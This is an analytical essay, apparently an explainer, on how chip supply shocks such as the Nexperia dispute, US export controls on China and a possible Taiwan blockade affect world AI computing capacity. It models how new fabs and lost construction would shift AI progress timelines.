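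For leading-edge chips, Germany and Japan differ more in who takes the risk. Germany relied on Intel, which could build elsewhere and soon ran short of money. Japan is paying for Rapidus itself, so no foreign board can cancel the project, but taxpayers will lose the most if it fails. Both countries lack customers for these chips. The European Commission notes that the industries Europe most wants to protect, such as cars, aerospace and defense, buy too few chips to keep a leading-edge fab busy. A blockade would not change this, because European carmakers would want the same older chips they bought before, and most companies that design AI accelerators would still be American.

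### Did the Nexperia dispute change anything?

Europe had a second, smaller shock in October 2025. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes cheap, simple diodes and transistors that go into almost every car. On September 30 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's main decisions, fearing that Wingtech would move production and technology out of Europe. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, where the company packaged most of the chips it made in Europe. Within weeks Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico, and European car makers warned that they might have to stop production too. In November China began to allow exports again, and the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control.

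In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a second Chips Act. The dates suggest that the Nexperia dispute was not the cause, although the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites it alongside the pandemic as a reason. The first act required a review by September 2026. In March 2025, 54 members of the European Parliament asked for a new act focused on AI chips, and the Commission opened a public consultation on September 5 of that year. All 27 EU governments signed a call for a stronger act on September 29, the day before the Dutch order.

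The first Chips Act reserved special treatment for projects that were the first of their kind in Europe, which many governments took to mean new technology. The proposal clarifies that a plant for older chips or for packaging can also qualify if it makes supply more secure, and the Commission cites Nexperia as a justification. The Commission also says its practice already allowed such aid, so the change may be smaller than it appears.

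The dispute also showed how little of the EU's emergency system worked. Once the member governments declare a crisis, the Commission can order a subsidized fab to serve critical customers first. But the governments have never declared one, the Commission had not written the detailed rules for such orders by the time of its evaluation, and the fabs subject to them will not be running until 2028. During the dispute, the Commission set up a small task force of experts from eight countries because coordinating all 27 would have been too slow. The Commission now plans to have a crisis manual by mid-2027.

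The main new idea for AI in the EU's second Chips Act is a European plant that would combine leading-edge processors with advanced packaging. It could start pilot production between 2030 and 2033. The plant is meant to reduce dependence on American and Asian AI chips, not to address a shortage of diodes. The proposed act was still before the European Parliament in late 2026. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) calls the first act's results "mixed" and criticizes its focus on very large fabs at the expense of design, packaging and demand.

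### China after October 2022

In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of the most powerful AI accelerators and of the machines for making advanced chips. This was closer to a blockade than the car-chip shortage was, because it took away the chips that AI needs. Unlike a blockade, though, the ban had no expected end and applied only to China.

China still obtained computing power for AI despite American export controls. Nvidia designed slower accelerators that it could legally sell there, and analysts think it sold about a million of one model, the H20, in 2024. Smugglers brought in better ones, and Chinese companies rented computing power abroad. Researchers at CSIS estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of accelerators, obtained more than two million processor chips that TSMC had made for another customer. In December 2025 Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia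 sell its H200 in China, but by then Beijing was telling Chinese companies to avoid Nvidia.

China's government was funding chip factories well before the recent supply shocks. The national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and a further 344 billion (about $47 billion) in May 2024. Local governments and state banks spend a great deal more.

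SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes the country's most advanced processors. In August 2023, less than a year after the controls began, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer SMIC chip. This shocked many people in Washington, although SMIC had shipped a simple 7-nanometer chip for bitcoin mining in 2021. By late 2025 SMIC was making phone chips on a process close to 5 nanometers, though with less tightly packed circuits than TSMC's 5-nanometer process.

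Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes yields. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's best AI processors worked, up from 20% a year earlier. If that is right, Huawei doubled its output of working processors from each wafer without a new fab. Yields should be able to rise further, but they cannot double again once they pass 50%.

Estimates of how many accelerators China makes vary widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. This suggests that either Kessler's figure was too low or the plan was optimistic.

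Memory may limit China more than processors do. China could import high-bandwidth memory until December 2024, when the United States restricted those exports too, and Huawei stockpiled it beforehand. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that once the stockpile ran out, memory would limit Huawei's production more than processors would. CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, aimed to produce HBM3 in 2026, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that SK Hynix had started making in 2022.

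The widest gap is in equipment. ASML has never been able to sell China its most advanced machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC uses older machines that print each layer in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more likely. The European Commission cites the Reuters report as a sign that ASML's dominance is under threat.

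### Did the controls make China's chip industry bigger?

Some people think the controls backfired. Edoardo Campanella and John Haigh of Harvard argued in the Taipei Times in 2025 that coercion might have sped up Chinese innovation, and that China "now has every reason" to develop its own chip industry. On this view, the controls helped Huawei by removing a better foreign rival from a huge market, as Napoleon's blockade did for French cotton spinners. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero. Chinese designers took the orders, and revenue at one of them, Cambricon, was more than 40 times higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier.

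A larger home market funds learning by doing and gives Chinese toolmakers their first serious customers. Before the controls, a fab in Shanghai had little reason to risk its output on an untested Chinese machine when it could buy a proven American one. Now it often has to buy the Chinese machine. If hysteresis works as it did in the fab example, the industry would survive the end of the controls.

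The opposing view is that China was going to build this industry anyway and has lost computing power in the meantime. The Big Fund dates from 2014, and in 2015 Beijing was already aiming for Chinese companies to meet most of the country's chip demand by 2025. According to the industry association SEMI, spending on chipmaking equipment in China rose from $13.5 billion in 2019 to $29.6 billion in 2021, before the October 2022 controls. It rose by a smaller percentage from 2022 to 2024, from $28.3 billion to $49.6 billion, and some of that spending was stockpiling by companies that feared the next ban.

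This evidence is weaker than it looks because US pressure began before October 2022. The United States nearly put the Chinese telecom company ZTE out of business in 2018, restricted Huawei in 2019 and cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Some of the spending in those years was surely a reaction, and only the plans of 2014 and 2015 clearly came before the pressure.

So far, the pessimists have the stronger case on AI capacity. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4% in 2026. Before the controls, China accounted for at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-center sales. If it could still buy that share, it would get roughly five times as much computing power from Nvidia as Huawei can make. Other Chinese designers, legal imports and smuggling narrow the gap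 but probably do not close it.

Huawei could still catch up later. If Nvidia's output of computing power doubles every year, Huawei would have to multiply its own by about 2.8 every year to go from 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 20% in 2031. That would be hard without the best lithography machines, and China would still have five more years of lost computing power to make up.

The two views are more compatible than their supporters usually admit. The controls may have both increased the number of chip factories in China and reduced the number of AI chips it has to use.

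World AI capacity may be slightly higher than it would have been without the export controls, even though China's is lower. TSMC and the memory makers were selling everything they could produce for AI, so the accelerators that China could not buy mostly went to other buyers. Any fab that China built because of the controls added to world capacity. A blockade would instead remove chips from the market.

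### What would settle the argument

A good test would compare products that the controls covered with products they didn't cover, as Hanlon compared machines for Indian cotton with other cotton machines. If the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking, output of 7-nanometer processors and high-bandwidth memory should have grown faster after 2022, relative to its earlier trend, than output of 28-nanometer chips, which China could still make with foreign tools. The same test would work for chipmaking equipment, because the controls blocked sales of only some machines.

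The comparison would be imperfect because frightened officials also funded the uncontrolled products, where China is strong. A forecast quoted in the Taipei Times article puts China's share of world capacity in 2032 at almost 40% for chips above 28 nanometers, but only 2% for chips below 10 nanometers. If the older chips grew just as fast as the restricted ones, national policy would explain the growth better than the controls would.

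When Washington loosens its export controls to allow sales of a good Nvidia chip, Chinese companies' orders show whether they prefer it to Huawei's. If they would quickly return to Nvidia, the domestic industry still depends on protection. But Beijing now discourages the use of foreign chips, so a lack of orders may reflect official pressure. Private companies' purchases for data centers outside China would be better evidence.

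Exports would be stronger evidence. French cotton spinners eventually sold abroad, where no tariff helped them. If Huawei sold its accelerators in countries that could also buy Nvidia's, without Chinese loans to finance the purchases, that would suggest the industry could survive without the controls. Better estimates of how much computing power China has installed would test the claim about AI capacity directly. They would have to include chips that companies have smuggled in or rent abroad, which nobody has much reason to report.

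### When governments buy the computing power

Governments can also add AI capacity by paying for data centers. Many of them have started to do so:

| Program | Announcement | Size |
|---|---|---|
| China's national network of data-center hubs | February 2022 | Eight regional hubs |
| Canada's public AI computing program | April 2024 | C$2 billion |
| Japan's aid to five cloud companies | April 2024 | Up to 72.5 billion yen |
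| United Kingdom's public computing plan | January 2025 | Twenty times as much by 2030 |
| EU AI gigafactories | February 2025 | €20 billion for up to five sites |
| South Korea's purchase from Nvidia | October 2025 | About 50,000 accelerators for the government |

None of these programs was set off by a cutoff in supply. China's came eight months before the October 2022 controls. The others followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when a surge in demand left companies everywhere short of accelerators. Most governments were more worried about falling behind than about running out of chips.

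The closest thing to a supply shock was a rule that the United States published in January 2025. It would have limited the number of advanced accelerators that most countries could buy, including 17 of the EU's 27 members, but Washington dropped it that May before it took effect. The EU announced its gigafactories, very large data centers for training AI, four weeks after the rule was published. The threat of limits may have made the EU's plan bigger, but it did not start it, because the Commission had been opening its public supercomputers to AI companies since January 2024.

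The wish for national control explains more. Evertiq's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act* (2026) describes a package of laws to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers of chips, AI and cloud computing. Canada calls its program "sovereign". A supply shock did change which chips go into China's data centers. In late 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese accelerators.

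Most of these programs buy chips without increasing production. When TSMC and the memory makers are already selling all they can produce, an accelerator bought for a public data center in Seoul leaves one fewer for private companies. The purchase raises national capacity without adding to world capacity, unless the extra orders persuade chipmakers to expand. Public orders are small for that purpose. If each of the EU's five gigafactories held 100,000 accelerators, as the Commission suggests, a fab the size of TSMC's first in Arizona could make all the processors in about a month, before allowing for defects.

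The Commission hopes to turn this demand into support for European chipmakers. It expects the EU's data centers to need 61.5 gigawatts of capacity by 2036, up from 12. Its second Chips Act would encourage public buyers to consider security of supply as well as price, but for now they have little European supply to choose from. The Commission forecasts that without a new policy, the gigafactories will run on foreign AI chips.

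## Models and forecasts: whether extra capacity would arrive in time to matter for AI

A fab that a government orders during a blockade would probably open three to five years later. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. At that pace a lost year of chips is easy to make up, because within a few years fabs will be making far more than the blockade took away, but a lost year of fab construction is much harder to recover from because it lowers output in every later year.

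The calculations below assume output doubles every year, which is a rounder rate. Growth has already slowed from about six times a year in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some evidence, though not conclusive, that it is slowing further.

### A lost year of chips

If the world's yearly output of AI computing power has been doubling and reaches 1 unit in the year before a blockade, the total made by then is 2 units, three-quarters of it from the last two years. That fits Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which attributes a large majority of the world's AI computing power to the last two years of shipments, even if old chips never wear out.

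The blockade removes 80% of the next year's output but leaves the fabs intact, and production then returns immediately to its old trend. From the fourth year on, new fabs raise world output by 25%.

| Year | Output, no crisis | Output, blockade | Total made, no crisis | Total made, blockade | Position against no crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Level |
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 2.4 | 9 months behind |
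| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 4 months behind |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 14.4 | 2 months behind |
| 4 | 16 | 20 | 32 | 34.4 | 1 month ahead |
| 5 | 32 | 40 | 64 | 74.4 | 3 months ahead |

The last column converts the gap into time, assuming the normal rate of growth. The lead never gets much beyond four months, however long the new fabs stay open.

The blockade cuts production by 1.6 units. Without the crisis, the world would make 16 units in year 4, so a 10% gain that year would make up the loss. At Epoch AI's faster rate of growth, a gain of about 5% would be enough. Even if half of the subsidized capacity only replaces fabs that companies would have built anyway, the total still slightly exceeds the no-crisis total in year 4, at 32.4 units against 32. If the blockade lasts two years, the total catches up in year 5.

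Two of the assumptions are generous. New fabs can add 25% throughout year 4 only if they open within three years of the start of the blockade, which is about as fast as TSMC managed in Kumamoto and much faster than in Arizona. Output can return to trend in year 2 only if Taiwan keeps expanding its capacity while it is cut off.

### A lost year of construction

It is hard to see how Taiwan could add chip capacity. ASML could not deliver lithography machines through a blockade, and TSMC might hesitate to build more fabs on an island that China had just closed off.

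Suppose instead that expansion stops for a year and then resumes at its old rate. Output in every later year is then half of what it would have been. A lasting gain of 25% raises it to 62.5%, which is still well short. Measured in time, the gain is worth

ln 1.25 / ln 2 ≈ 0.32 years,

or just under four months of normal growth, so the world stays about eight months behind for good. At 2.5 times a year the gain is worth only three months.

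To close the gap completely, the crisis would have to double world output or make it grow faster. If output grows 2.2 times a year after the lost year, instead of doubling, it reaches 2.2^(t−1) in year t, compared with 2^t without the crisis. The two are equal when

t = ln 2.2 / (ln 2.2 − ln 2) ≈ 8.3 years.

The total number of chips made takes longer still and catches up only in the tenth year. Longer delays take proportionally longer to make good:

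| Delay to expansion | Later output, with no gain from new fabs | Delay left after a lasting 25% gain | Time to catch up if output grows 2.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 71% of no-crisis level | 2 months | 4 years |
| 1 year | 50% | 8 months | 8 years |
| 20 months | 31% | 16 months | 14 years |
| 3 years | 12.5% | 2 years 8 months | 25 years |

These figures assume that AI hardware output keeps growing quickly. The extra fabs would matter more if growth were slower. If output grew by only 25% a year, for example, a 25% gain would make up for a full year's delay. But slower growth would also prolong the glut when Taiwan's chips come back, making it harder for the extra fabs to stay in business.

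The effect of a real blockade would probably fall between a lost year of chips and a lost year of construction. Some of the machines that ASML had built for Taiwan could go to clean rooms in Arizona, Japan or South Korea, and others could be stored and installed quickly in Taiwanese fabs afterwards, which would shorten the delay. But world output could end up 25% higher only if ASML and the other equipment makers built more machines than they would have without the crisis.

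Financial trouble could also delay new capacity. Insurance Journal (2026) published an estimate that a war over Taiwan would cut economic output in its first year by 6.6% in the United States, 11% in China and 23% in South Korea, which makes most of the memory for AI. It also reported that stock markets, which depend heavily on hopes for AI, could crash. AI companies have been able to keep buying chips through a smaller shock. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the 2026 war in Iran disrupted 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%, but Epoch AI did not expect even a prolonged war to slow the growth of AI computing much. This is only partly reassuring about Taiwan, because data centers can pay more for electricity when energy is scarce, but paying more would not make up for a lack of chips.

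### How long Taiwan's output would take to replace

Recovery from a conflict could be quick if Taiwan's fabs survive. Participants in a tabletop exercise reported by Digitimes expected orders for advanced chips to return to Taiwan once its fabs restarted, as long as the conflict had not damaged TSMC's ability to produce.

Estimates of how long recovery would take if Taiwan's fabs were destroyed range from under two years to more than a decade. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report estimating that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion in which world microprocessor production falls to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. Defense Priorities quotes an industry estimate of at least three years. A researcher at the agency that runs Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has six major fabs, thought a single missile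 strike there could stop iPhone production for about three years, according to Tom's Hardware. A report covered by Taipei Times (2023) named South Korea and Japan as the obvious places to replace Taiwan's advanced fabs, but said this would take years and huge investment.

Part of the disagreement is about what has to be replaced. A rival could match TSMC's technology without having enough fabs to match its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that a fab takes three to five years to build, so 20 months is plausible for catching up in technology but not for replacing all the lost production. Fifteen years is more plausible if the world also loses TSMC's engineers and the companies that supply its fabs.

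A blockade could cause some of the same losses without an attack. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that an invader could not operate the company's fabs because they depend on constant contact with other countries for materials, spare parts, software and help with faults. A blockade would interrupt most of those supplies. Because so little advanced production takes place elsewhere, the loss in the first year could exceed 80%. If it were 95%, new fabs would have to add 12% in year 4 instead of 10% to make up for it, so the exact size of the loss matters much less than any delay to construction.

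### How many chips AI companies could take from phone makers

AI companies would not have to wait for new fabs if they could outbid phone and PC makers for the remaining wafers. In 2025, phone and PC makers still used a lot of capacity that AI companies could have bid for, but AI companies have since taken much of it on the processes that the newest accelerators need.

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026) estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027, as Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their accelerators to that process. Taking all the remaining 3-nanometer wafers would have increased AI companies' supply by about two-thirds in 2026, but would add only 16% in 2027. They could take more capacity from other customers on the 2-nanometer process, where SemiAnalysis expects Apple to account for 48% of production,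 but they would have to redesign their 3-nanometer accelerators to make them there. TSMC already gives AI customers priority. Phones fell from 46% of its revenue in 2020 to 29% in 2025, while high-performance computing, which includes AI, rose from 36% to 58%.

During a blockade, the companies would bid mainly for wafers from Phoenix, Samsung and Intel. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has joined Nvidia's data-center supply chain and won work from Tesla, so some designs could move there sooner than they could have a few years ago. Moving most accelerators to another manufacturer's process would still take the two or three years that Dan Kim mentioned.

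Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers going into phones in 2026, about 109,000, could make about 700,000 extra Rubin accelerators. That is only six or seven accelerators per wafer, although about 30 pairs of large processor chips fit on a wafer. Defective chips and the other processors and network chips that an AI server needs probably account for part of the difference. A fab may therefore supply far fewer accelerators than one would estimate by counting only the large chips that fit on its wafers.

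Based on these wafer figures, a 25% gain in 2026 would have required at least 14,000 more 3-nanometer wafers a month, less than the 20,000 a month that TSMC planned for its first fab in Phoenix. By year 4 of the example, AI output is 16 times as high. If better chips and extra wafers each provide a fourfold increase, a 25% gain would then require about three fabs of that size. Governments and companies could afford these fabs at $20 billion to $40 billion each, but it would be difficult to open them all within about three years, on top of everything companies were going to build anyway.

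Memory and packaging would have to grow as well:

- **Memory.** High-bandwidth memory needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free enough ordinary memory to equal nearly 80% of the year's demand for high-bandwidth memory. But the wafers behind it could make only about a third as many bits of the high-bandwidth kind, or roughly 27% of demand. Memory makers would also want higher prices before switching, because ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable.
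- **Packaging.** By early 2026 packaging was easier to get, partly because Amkor, Taiwan's ASE and Intel could do some of it. In a blockade ASE's plants in Taiwan would be cut off too.

A blockade of Taiwan could ease the memory shortage for a while, because consumer device makers that could not get Taiwanese processors would need less memory, and South Korean plants could stockpile high-bandwidth memory until Taiwan's fabs reopened. TSMC would then need spare capacity to turn that stockpile into accelerators quickly. But Chiam and colleagues expected its 3-nanometer lines to run at more than 100% of their official capacity in late 2026, and said that TSMC would be unable to meet demand for two years because it lacked clean rooms.

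AI laboratories could also buy access to chips that are already in data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 was equal to about 16 million Nvidia H100 accelerators, of which laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic used a small fraction. A laboratory that raised its share of the world's total from 10% to 20% would double its computing power, which normally takes a year. The most advanced models could therefore keep improving through a blockade, while other users had less computing power.

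### From lost computing power to lost progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, provide a way to estimate how much a loss of computing power would slow AI progress. They measure progress by the "time horizon" used by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. The time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the software tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

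In their model, the time horizon Y depends on the computing power used for training, C, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(AC).

Better algorithms come from experiments, which use computing power E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ sets how much additional experiments speed up progress. Eventually, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Since both the time horizon and computing power grew at steady rates in the past, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the two growth rates are proportional. If the computing power used for research and development grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

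This result depends mainly on the assumption that computing power, not researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. That assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without more chips. The model also assumes that companies split their research computing between training and experiments in steady proportions, and that the relationship seen up to 2025 continues.

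Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. A single slope linking computing power to time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the companies had trained the models. They call the evidence limited because it covers only two families and shows some signs of diminishing returns at the top of the range.

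Their forecasts concern a gradual slowdown, based on OpenAI's spending projections, rather than a blockade. Growth in the company's computing power slows around 2028. In 2033, AI then reaches a 50% success rate on tasks that take people a month, whereas on the old trend it would have done so in 2029. The delay is seven years for an 80% success rate. When they allowed for diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks at a 50% success rate grew from two years to seven.

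In the two examples above, the model implies that AI progress falls behind or gets ahead by about as many months as computing power does. These delays are shorter than those in the OpenAI forecast because growth returns to its old rate after the blockade, whereas in the forecast it stays slower for years.

The figures for the first two years are the least reliable, because the model describes steady growth and takes months to adjust to a change. Laboratories would keep their existing algorithms when chips stopped arriving, so the initial setback should be smaller than modelled. But they would run fewer experiments, so some of the damage would appear later. They could also protect research by serving fewer customers, which would reduce their revenue.

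When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, the result changed little. Halving the growth of computing power cut progress by about 45% instead of 50%. That estimate depends on the number of researchers continuing to grow during the slowdown. As AI does more of the research, a chip shortage would also limit the number of researchers, because AI researchers need chips to run. But if AI researchers found much more efficient algorithms with the chips they had, the model would overstate how much the shortage would slow progress.

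### The fullest case for a long delay

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, expect that a war over Taiwan would delay AI by years. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor. They list ten conditions for reaching it by 2043, estimate the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiply these probabilities to get 0.4%.

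War is one of the ten. The forecast includes a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, mostly because of Taiwan, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past that year, which makes the combined chance 30%.

The 40% estimate starts from a 2021 survey of six superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Their median estimate was a 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan killing at least 100 people within five years. At a constant rate, that becomes 26% over ten years and 36% over 15. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned toward about 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war, then raised the total because they think progress toward AGI would make war more likely. A country that expected to lose its exports and military power to a rival's AI might attack before that happened.

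They list many ways to lose TSMC's output even without a long war, including sabotage by its own employees, a lack of imported gas or spare parts, and toolmakers disabling their software. Fear of another crisis could also stop investment in new fabs while the existing ones kept running, which would be the lost construction in the example above.

They expect production to recover over the medium term by shifting to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's fabs abroad, such as those in Arizona. This would take years because the other fabs would have no free capacity and moving chip designs between fabs is slow. Prices would soar as AI companies tried to outbid Apple. They don't consider whether the rebuilding might leave the world with more capacity than it would otherwise have had. But they treat war mostly as a delay, putting the chance of avoiding derailment by war at 70% for 2043 and 90% for 2100.

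AI progress has made some of their other assumptions outdated. They expected early AI systems to be too costly and unreliable to speed up technology much, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. They thought willingness to spend, rather than a lack of researchers, limited progress in 2023. By 2026, according to Chiam and colleagues, the largest cloud companies would have spent even more if they could have bought enough chips. TSMC no longer makes every advanced AI chip, though it still makes most of them.

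Their account of what war would do to chips has held up better. Other fabs have even less room to take over TSMC's work now that demand for AI has pushed the industry to its limits. The 75% figure is more doubtful because they assume that transformative AGI, if it comes by 2043, will probably come near the end of that period. They advise readers who expect it within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimate of the chance of derailment.

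### When a conflict might come

US officials now doubt that China will invade Taiwan before 2028, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Xi Jinping has told the Chinese military to be ready by 2027, but an anti-corruption campaign has slowed its preparations and left only Xi and one other active member on the seven-seat commission that runs it. Beijing also wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. Officials think the risk will rise if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party wins a fourth term, especially if President Lai Ching-te stays in office.

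*China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that the DPP made large gains in local elections but failed to defeat opposition incumbents in key cities. That makes the 2028 election hard to predict.

Other observers disagree about the overall risk. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, argues that talk of a 2027 invasion overstates the danger and causes needless panic. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China’s Military*, points to years of preparation, including ferries adapted to launch armored vehicles, equipment for landing troops without a port, and a rapidly growing missile force. These preparations are evidence of what China might be able to do, but its intentions are harder to observe.

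There are also some numerical forecasts:

| Forecast | Invasion | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, May 2023, by 2030 | 29% | 35% |
| Metaculus, May 2023, by 2035 | 40% | 45% |
| Manifold, 2025 or 2026, by the end of 2027 | 22% | Not included |
| Manifold, 2025 or 2026, before 2030 | 37% | Not included |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected the figures from Metaculus, a forecasting site. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes the prices from Manifold, where people bet with play money. Its author thought 22% was probably a bit high and had bet against it. The later report about US officials' thinking also suggests a lower figure for 2027. If China does nothing before 2028, the Manifold prices imply about a 19% chance of an invasion in the following two years.

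The chance of a blockade that leaves Taiwan's fabs intact matters most for extra AI capacity, but the table's only numerical forecast of a blockade is more than three years old. *Superintelligence Strategy* says only that many analysts see a "double-digit probability" of an invasion within a decade.

Progress in AI could hasten a conflict. Lawfare suggests that if Chinese leaders thought the United States was close to a breakthrough in AI, they might try to slow it down. If they did so with a blockade, it would come when AI was advancing fastest and a fab that takes four years to build would be least useful.

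### Would the new fabs come too late?

Some AI policy writers think building fabs makes little difference to how advanced AI turns out. If AI advances fast, they argue, the most important changes will happen before a new fab opens. If it advances slowly, chips will go to the buyers who can earn the most from them, so it matters little which country makes them.

Even if the argument about slow progress is right about national advantage, extra fabs would still increase the world's supply of chips. Critics also reply that chips do not move freely, because a few companies control the hardest manufacturing steps and governments restrict sales.

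A more serious argument is that AI may progress too fast for extra capacity to arrive in time. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fabs started at the end of 2026 would open between late 2029 and late 2031, so nearly all the chips available for that goal will come from fabs that are already running or under construction. New fabs built in response to a blockade in 2028 would open in about 2031 to 2033.

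AI progress may, however, be slower than the laboratories hope. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that some of the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, have median dates in the 2030s for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. OpenAI's projections suggest that computing power may also grow more slowly than before. If important advances come between about 2030 and 2035, fabs started in the late 2020s could still affect the result.

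Another reply is that an automated researcher would increase the demand for chips, because the company that had it would want to run many copies and other businesses would want to use the systems it developed. A fab that opened after the first automated researcher could therefore still affect how widely people used AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which discusses how countries might limit AI, makes a related distinction between selling chips and being able to make them. Chips last only a few years, so selling them has a fairly short effect, while a country that can make them may go on producing them for many years. This reply is weaker if AI improves its own software so quickly that the most important decisions are made within months.

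The table below applies the earlier example to a blockade that begins in January 2028, with new fabs adding 25% from 2031. Its last column combines the loss of 80% of a year's chips with a one-year construction delay.

| End of year | Computing power if the blockade only costs chips | Computing power if construction also slips by a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 9 months behind | 10 months behind |
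| 2029 | 4 months behind | 11 months behind |
| 2030 | 2 months behind | 12 months behind |
| 2031 | 1 month ahead | 10 months behind |
| 2032 | 3 months ahead | 9 months behind |

OpenAI's target date would fall in the third month of such a blockade. If the company met its target four years late, in March 2032, and construction had stayed on schedule, the world would by then have slightly more computing power for AI than without the blockade. If construction had slipped by a year, the world's computing power for AI would still be more than nine months behind where it would have been without the blockade.
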